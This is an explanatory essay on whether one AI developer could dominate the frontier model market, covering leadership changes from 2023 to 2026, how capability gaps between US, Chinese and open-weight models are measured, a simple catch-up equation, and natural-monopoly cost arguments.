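# Could one AI developer run away with the lead? Monopoly, catching up and the size of capability gaps

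## What a lead is, what a monopoly is, and who is at the front

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest ones available to the public, and other American developers and many Chinese ones are mostly some months behind. Some economists, investors and people who work on AI policy expect one developer to pull so far ahead that nobody catches it again, while others expect rivals to keep copying each advance soon after it appears, as they mostly have since 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for AI models, that if a model could do any mental work a person can, "the market for foundation models would be the entire economy". Whoever controlled the models would then hold political power too, they write. They call that scenario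 speculative but think economists should prepare for it.

### A lead and a monopoly are different things

People who ask whether AI will end in a monopoly usually want to know both whether a lead in ability will last or grow and whether it will give the leader market power. Economists define market power as the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing customers. A company can have either a lead or market power without the other.

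Google had a lead but little market power in the autumn of 2026. On 28 October its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the combined test score that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, keeps for AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google was then offering the model only to selected users, and at half price. Within three weeks two rival models ranked above all of Google's. The discount alone doesn't show that Google lacked market power, because a seller may cut its launch price to win customers it plans to charge more later. But Google could hardly hold customers to a high price for a model that most of them could not yet buy.

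Nvidia shows the reverse, that a company can dominate a market without having a leading model. It designs the chips on which most developers train and run their models, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that it had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. None of the five top-ranked models they list for September 2024 was Nvidia's. Market share is only indirect evidence of market power, but buyers with almost no other supplier have little bargaining power.

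A clear case is harder to find in the market for models. OpenAI in September 2024 comes closest. Rivals had almost matched its ability, yet it still had far more users and revenue. But it could not control prices. The price of a given amount of output from its GPT-4 models had fallen by 92% in less than 18 months, and Korinek and Vipra thought the leading developers were close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit.

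Economists also speak of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Whether AI is one depends on costs. Even if it is, the company with the best model may not become the monopolist.

### How developers make and sell a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

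Inference means running the finished model for users. A developer pays for training before it has sold anything, and pays the same whether a thousand people or a billion then use the model, whereas inference costs money with every use. Both training and inference use compute, the computing power that comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Meta says it trained the models it launched in October 2026 in a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

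Reasoning models moved part of the cost of AI from training to inference. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach these models to write out their working at length before they answer. Longer working generally gives a better answer but costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index on low effort, at $0.98 a task, and 58 on maximum effort, at $10.04 a task. A customer can therefore buy more or less ability from the same model. Agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools, take this further because they can run a command, read the result and try again, sometimes for hours.

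Developers also differ in what they release. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. Open source also requires the training data and code. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on computers its owner controls, and users send it requests. The owner can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, which nobody can do with weights that others have already downloaded.

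### Who led, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and, by Korinek and Vipra's account, led the field in language models from then on. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. When they circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google received 7%.

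A year after that first draft, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, according to a leaderboard on which users compare two answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4's original level of ability had become common, but OpenAI had improved too, and its newest model still ranked first. Its lead was small, with about a 52% chance of winning a comparison with Google's best model. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, and when Google took it that summer, OpenAI released an update within a week. The most striking newcomer was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which reached the top three 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the market was to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum", though almost no one can afford to.

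In late 2024 OpenAI took a new lead with o1, its first reasoning model. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual survey of the field, links OpenAI's o-series to the point at which reasoning became useful at scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek, then little known and grown out of a hedge fund's side project, followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value on the news, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

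Investors may have read too much into R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one used it for economically valuable work. The paper dates the real arrival of open models to the summer of 2026, when the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. So a rival may match the leader's test scores well before it has a model that customers would switch to.

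By then, customers were paying for agents. Fortune (2026) reported in May that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, as businesses took up its coding agent, Claude Code. That spring Anthropic also limited access to its Mythos model to a select group of users, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. It said it would wait for better safeguards against hackers before a wider release. From that point on, a ranking of public models covers only what developers choose to sell, and outsiders mostly have to guess how far ahead the unreleased models are.

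The top public models were close together in autumn 2026. On 1 September Claude Fable 5.1 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then went ahead on the research group Epoch AI's scale, by 166 points to 164. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra's lead came from mathematics and that Fable 5.1 remained better at programming. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI both announced stronger and cheaper models, as Campbell reported for Engadget in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (2026).

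Google's return is the most important episode for judging whether leads last. Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new closed model above its small, fast Flash class. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points higher than its last model above Flash and level with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in one major ranking. Google had dropped out of the leading group and returned to the top of that ranking within a year, but its money and chips make it an unusual case among developers that fall behind.

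### The field in December 2026

The table lists the developers whose names recur in the dispute, with recent models from each.

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder; Muse Glimmer (open-weight) |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.7 |
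| Amazon | US | Ergo (open-weight) |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron (open-weight) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max; Qwen3 (open-weight) |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 |

Which model ranks first depends on the evaluation. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads Artificial Analysis' index with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts that model third with 61. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's scale, but by late November the investor newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI's best model was tied with it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases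 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on work such as chip design, finance and law, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but finds it poor at software engineering.

Ordinary users rank the models differently again. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's models held the first three places in the week to 22 November, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Fable 5.2 was only seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. First and seventh place were 24 points apart, which by the usual formula for such ratings means that the top model would beat the seventh in about 53 comparisons out of 100.

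Commentators disagree about whether two or three companies are in front. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August of an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", and Parekh still calls it a two-horse race, partly because of revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI's were heading for about $70 billion. Benaich and Gul include Google as a third leader. Judging by ability alone, three is the better count after October.

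Prices do not show who has market power either. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their top models, which could mean that they compete closely or that neither sees a need to undercut the other. The cost of completing a task varies far more than the list price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the average cost of one of its test tasks at $26.54 for that model, against $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon, which scores four points lower. Anthropic can evidently charge much more for a slightly better model, but only where the last few points matter, and Kan and colleagues observe that the expense is already not worthwhile for many tasks.

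Meta has made the most determined attempt to catch up with the three leaders. In October it presented Muse Wonder as proof that it could build a frontier model, not only distribute AI through its apps, and the Arena votes give that claim some support. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models and places it about six months behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, is about three months behind.

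China has more AI developers than America, and some come from unexpected industries. Gul's favourite example is Meituan, a food-delivery company. It entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This suggests that a well-funded outsider can still enter the business, but it doesn't show that Meituan is near the front, because use on a marketplace reflects price as well as ability.

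### Compounding or copying

Some people think a lead in AI compounds. The best model earns the most money, the money buys compute, and the compute trains a better model, until no other firm can catch up. Anthropic made a version of this argument in an early 2023 pitch deck for investors, predicting that companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by AIwire (2023). Anthropic was raising money, so it had a reason to say this, and it referred to companies in the plural, not a single winner. It is too early to test this prediction, because the subsequent cycles are only now beginning. But developers can now use their best model to help build the next one, which was mostly hypothetical in 2023 and could help a leader stay ahead. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led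 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still set the tasks.

The other camp thinks each advance is soon copied. In this view, the leader pays for the discovery, but much of the benefit goes to fast followers, developers that match its earlier models soon after and at lower cost. Mozilla says of open models that "the gap resets every release cycle". According to Cloutier and colleagues, investors fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, the model itself will become a commodity and the leading developers will lose their profit margins.

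The history since 2023 favours the view that copying keeps rivals close to the leader. However, rivals did much of their catching up while the leader's base models were improving slowly. Parekh's chart of how well OpenAI's base models predict text shows little change from late 2023 to 2025, then steep improvement in 2026. That measure leaves out the gains from reasoning, so OpenAI was still progressing in the slow period, but followers may find it harder to catch a leader that is improving faster. Some developers have also fallen behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all among the top four in September 2024 and are the front three now, while xAI and Meta, the other two on that earlier list, have lost ground. Copying has stopped any one developer from pulling away, but not everyone who reached the front has stayed there. One possible outcome, which neither camp's slogan describes, is that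 a small group stays ahead of the rest without any member pulling away from the others.

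## How large the gaps are and how they are measured

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and by the next day people disagreed about how far behind China was. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena votes in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind the American frontier on one index and about five months behind on another. Both calculations are sound, and they differ because the indexes weight different abilities. People who talk about "the gap" often don't say which index they mean.

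### Points and months

The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two developers' best models at the same moment, expressed in points on some scale. The time lag restates this gap as the number of months since the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Past test results are enough to calculate it. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability, so estimating it requires a forecast.

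Suppose a follower is 7 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, so the time lag is six months. But if the follower gains only 7 points a year, it will need a year to reach the leader's present level. People who say that China is six months behind nearly always mean the time lag, but a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs to know how long the follower will take to catch up to where the leader is now.

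A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its scale since the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 7 points is a lag of fourteen months at 6 points a year, but only six months at 14 points a year. So a follower could more than halve its lag in months without narrowing the gap in points. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind, less than before, "but the months are denser now".

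### How ECI and the Artificial Analysis index work

No single benchmark, or standard test, can track models for long, because strong models soon get nearly everything right on an old one and weak models get nearly everything wrong on a new one. Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with the same problem in schools, which need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI applies that theory to AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale of ability.

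Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 would score 73% and a model at 145 would score 27%. With a slope of 0.6, the same models would score 95% and 5%. A steep benchmark is therefore very good at separating models close to its difficulty but almost useless for separating models far from it.

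A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model can therefore be rated without a score on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard benchmark is evidence of more ability than 60% on an easy one. Only differences in ability enter the equation, so the scale's starting point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's figures put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. On that scale, GPT-4 was at 126 in March 2023 and Fable 5 was at 162 in June 2026.

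These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Scores also change as new test results come in. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 156.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data to 154.6 in the September data. That two-point drop equals nearly two months of progress at the frontier, so lags quoted to the week deserve little trust.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same theory, which gives each task a difficulty but no slope. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

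The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted sum of benchmark results on a scale from 0 to 100. Its makers choose the benchmarks and fix the weights. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and the index takes no account of how hard each benchmark is. For that reason scaling01 calls it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers ECI for general ability. That seems fair, but Artificial Analysis may be the better guide to whether a rival could take the leader's business, because customers pay for everyday usefulness. ECI also depends on human choices, because it can only combine benchmarks that people have built and run.

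### Kimi K3, step by step

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2, by combining the few results Epoch AI had published at the time with Moonshot's own figures. That score is just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3's lag was therefore between 4.4 months, measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.3 months, measured from GPT-5.3 Codex.

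Epoch AI later put Kimi K3 at 157.3, still between the same two models. Fable 5, the leading public model that July, was 5 points higher. However, Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from about 155 to 160. That uncertainty alone means the lag could be anywhere from just under four months to just over seven.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same method of comparing it with neighbouring models gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months there. Kimi K3's uneven abilities probably explain much of the difference. It was close to the best at coding and agent tasks, which dominate that index, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported in its announcement, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the set.

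Another method is to fit a smooth line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. This gives a gap of 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis and 6.1 months on ECI. The result depends less on which model came out most recently, but it is slow to reflect a real break in the trend, and Kimi K3 may have been such a break.

The forward-looking lag was longer. Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. If Moonshot kept up its pace, it would reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. On the slower trend for all the leading Chinese models, a model would reach it in March 2027, after 11 months.

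Forecasts of when a gap will close depend heavily on the index. Trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index have China overtaking America in late 2027, while those on ECI never cross. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used past changes in open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index to predict the day it would disappear. On that day, Raschka used the same index and found the best open-weight model still about three months behind.

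### Why published lags run from six weeks to fourteen months

Most published estimates come from a few testers. Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models and Chinese models lag, and its *Open-weight models* adds a result from a furniture-assembly test. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek and then published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two estimates concern hacking, or "cyber", ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

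| Source | Date | Who is behind | Measured on | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since 2023 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, average for 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
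| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
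| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because testers define catching up differently. For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This test was generous, because an open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The stricter figure fits the rest of Epoch AI's data better, since the average gap over the same period was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

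The size of the gap also depends on which follower is measured. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, yet Epoch AI's average lag for China was about twice its average for open-weight models over roughly the same years. Part of the reason is that the open-weight average also includes American models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a gap of zero. The rule was also stricter for China, whose models had to come within one point of the American score. China's longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

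The largest differences between estimates of the gap depend on whether developers have seen the test questions. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and the score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, and it found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old, while CAISI found it similar to a model from the previous December.

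CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how the choice of test can make its gap with Mythos Preview nearly disappear. On three sets of mathematics contest problems, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as Mythos Preview, because those tests have become too easy to separate the two. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

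The pattern holds across more benchmarks. The gap can be measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, say 40%, and the first open-weight model reaching it. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, this gap was about 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is.

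Robustness, meaning how reliably a model copes with varied real work, is harder to test. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert judges closed models to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues had the same experience, though theirs is one office's opinion. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools around the model were better.

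AISI's hacking tests offer firmer evidence because they include both short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models in general. Still, the wider gap on the long task is what one would expect if short tests understate how far a trailing model is behind.

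AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests the follower was gaining. But the models GLM-5.2 had caught up with came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models took full control of the target program 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A lag measured by how long ago the leaders had the follower's current ability doesn't reflect a jump like this until the follower starts to match it, so a short lag in July was compatible with a long wait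 before the follower caught up with the newest models. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months for October suggests that the wait was not over by then.

In mid-2026, the gap for open-weight models on general tests was roughly four to seven months. It was shorter for coding and agent work, and closer to eight months or more on questions that developers had not seen.

### How often first place changes hands

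The gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much smaller. In Epoch AI's list of record models, going by its central estimates, first place passed from one of the three to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, and no other company held it. In eight of the nine changes, the new leader beat the old record by less than 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Fable 5 had the smallest margin in the reasoning period, at 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

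The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points in September 2024. That was more than a year's progress at the pace of the time, and it came from o1-mini being the first of a new kind of model. Google passed OpenAI's best model in March 2025.

OpenAI led for roughly 86% of the time between the release of GPT-4 and that of Fable 5, so the race was less even than the number of lead changes suggests. Google led twice in this period, for 16 days and 23 days, and Anthropic led twice in 2024, for about four months in total. A company can evidently stay ahead for most of three years with a lead of a few points, provided it responds quickly to each challenge.

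Since then first place has changed hands at least twice more, going to OpenAI in September 2026 and back to Anthropic in November. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave a forecast of about 168 for mid-November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the 90% range. The leaders are therefore scoring above the old trend, and a follower that stays the same number of months behind may be falling further behind in points.

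Faster releases also make the lead pass between companies more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a frontier model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days when reasoning models were new. A company looks further ahead the day after it releases a model than it does a month later.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

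Most of these estimates date a model from its public release, but developers have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the company's report on the model, which scaling01 cites. Anthropic gave the model a limited release six weeks later, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which has about the same ECI, to the public. If staff were using the same model in February that Anthropic later announced, which isn't certain, the company had this level of ability 105 days before ordinary customers did.

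Such delays aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate the same delay for Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February.

The lag between two developers' releases differs from the true lag if one developer holds its finished models longer than the other. If the leader holds a finished model for four months and the follower for one, then five months between their releases means eight months between their finished models. American developers do more safety testing than Chinese ones, and scaling01 guesses that this makes the true lag about a month longer than the lag between releases. The effect may be larger for a model as sensitive as Mythos Preview.

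Unreleased models affect the forward-looking lag most. Leaving out Mythos Preview didn't change the estimate that Kimi K3 was five months behind, because Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview and the method only measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. But leaving it out did matter for how far Moonshot still had to go. CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview and found it well ahead of the best public models in its comparison at writing working attacks on software, scoring 57% against 41% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of security puzzles.

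### Gaps that open and close in cycles

Averages over several years hide how gaps have opened and closed. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. In each era, a leading developer finds a new method and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

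Cloutier and colleagues measure the gap on a scale where the best model of each era scores 100. The gap was 36 points at the start of the early scaling era and 12 points at the start of the reasoning era. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

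That rule is based on three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. Followers took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than half. More importantly, a follower can match the first model of an era and still trail the current leader. Kimi K2.6 was still more than 7 ECI points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the day Moonshot released it. The evidence that followers copy each new method faster than the last is stronger than the evidence that they will soon draw level with the leader.

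### A simple catch-up equation

Simple arithmetic shows how a follower can copy quickly for years and still stay behind. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a follower adopts better technology faster the further behind it is, because there is more to copy. The example here is loosely based on their idea and uses round numbers for illustration, not estimates from data.

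Let the leader gain g_L points a year. The follower gains g_F points by its own work, plus a share s of the gap G by learning from the leader. Then

change in the gap per year = g_L − g_F − s × G.

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

G = (g_L − g_F) / s.

If g_L = 14, the frontier's recent pace on ECI, g_F = 8 and s = 0.75, the gap settles at (14 − 8) / 0.75 = 8 points, or about seven months of the leader's progress. At that distance the follower gains 8 points a year by its own work and 6 by copying, which matches the leader's 14, so the gap stays the same.

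The gap moves back towards 8 points from either side. If the leader jumps to 14 points ahead, the follower gains more than 10 points a year from copying and the gap shrinks. If the follower gets within 4 points, it has less left to copy and the gap grows. Half of any departure from 8 points disappears in about eleven months. The follower catches up completely only if g_F is at least as large as g_L, and the leader pulls away without limit only if s is zero.

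This makes the dispute between compounding and copying more precise. People who predict a runaway leader expect g_L − g_F to keep growing or s to fall towards zero. These numbers are affected by compute, secrecy, staff changing employers, training on a rival's outputs and AI that speeds up research.

The base case matches the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, but other parameter values match it equally well. With g_F = 11 and s = 0.375, the gap also settles at 8 points, though any departure from that level then takes 22 months to shrink by half. No single set of values fits the whole record. In January 2025, four months after reasoning models appeared, DeepSeek's R1 was only 3 ECI points below o1, far closer than the base case would allow. Either reasoning was unusually easy to copy or DeepSeek had already made substantial progress towards it independently, and we can't tell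 which from the scores alone.

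## Training costs and the natural monopoly argument

A follower could stay within months of the leader for years and still go out of business, if the market pays for only one developer's training. People who call AI a natural monopoly have this danger in mind. Economists define the term through costs. Write C(Q) for the least that one firm must spend to supply a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive when

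C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2),

that is, when one firm can supply the whole amount for less than two firms that divide it between them. A market is a natural monopoly if this holds for every way of dividing up what customers want to buy.

### A worked example

Suppose that training a model costs $100 million, each answer costs 1 cent to produce, and customers want 10 billion answers. A single firm spends $100 million on training and $100 million on answers, or 2 cents an answer. If two firms split the customers equally, each spends $100 million on training and $50 million on answers. Their total is $300 million, or 3 cents an answer, and if their models are equally good, customers get nothing for the extra money.

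Suppose the two firms compete on price alone. At 3 cents, both break even. If one cuts its price to 2.9 cents, it wins every customer and takes in $290 million against costs of $200 million. Its rival has already spent $100 million on training and can't get it back. Any price above 1 cent is therefore better for the rival than selling nothing, so it undercuts the first firm. The price cuts stop at 1 cent, where each firm covers the cost of producing answers but recovers none of its training cost. A second firm that expects this never enters, and the first can then charge well over 2 cents.

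This result holds only if firms sell the same thing, customers switch freely and each firm has enough capacity to serve everybody. Real industries often don't meet these conditions. Airlines and power plants have high fixed costs and low costs per extra customer, but *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that neither turned out to be a natural monopoly.

A natural monopoly can be strong or so weak that it hardly matters, depending on the size of the market. If C(Q) = F + c × Q, where F is the fixed cost and c the cost per use, a second firm always adds exactly F to the total, so costs are subadditive however many customers there are. But if customers wanted 100 billion answers, one firm would spend $1.1 billion and two would spend $1.2 billion. The second training run would add 9% to the total, compared with 50% in the smaller market.

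### The case that AI fits

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied this reasoning to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Training a model takes a great deal of computing, while answering a query takes very little, so the average cost per query keeps falling as the number of queries grows. He concluded that AI applications of this kind "seem computationally subadditive", a phrase Goldstein and Salib quote. He and Ganesh Sitaraman went further in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which treats the cost of training as a barrier to new firms and calls for regulation without waiting for a monopoly to form. Both works also rely on an argument about user data, which concerns demand more than cost.

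Narechania conceded in 2022 that software's fixed costs, though high compared with the cost of distributing it, are small next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less. That was reasonable then, but by November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Commitments of that size make AI look much more like a utility than like ordinary software.

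Korinek and Vipra reach a similar worry through economics. In a paper drafted in 2023 and published in 2025, they examine how the costs of foundation models could concentrate the market, and they identify large economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale mean that the cost per unit falls as a firm sells more. Economies of scope mean that one firm can make several products for less than specialists could make them separately. A general-purpose model offers both, because a developer can adapt the same trained weights to programming, translation or customer service and spread the training cost over all of them. A specialist in translation has to recover its training cost from translation alone. Korinek and Vipra also describe the weights as non-rivalrous, meaning that one customer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others.

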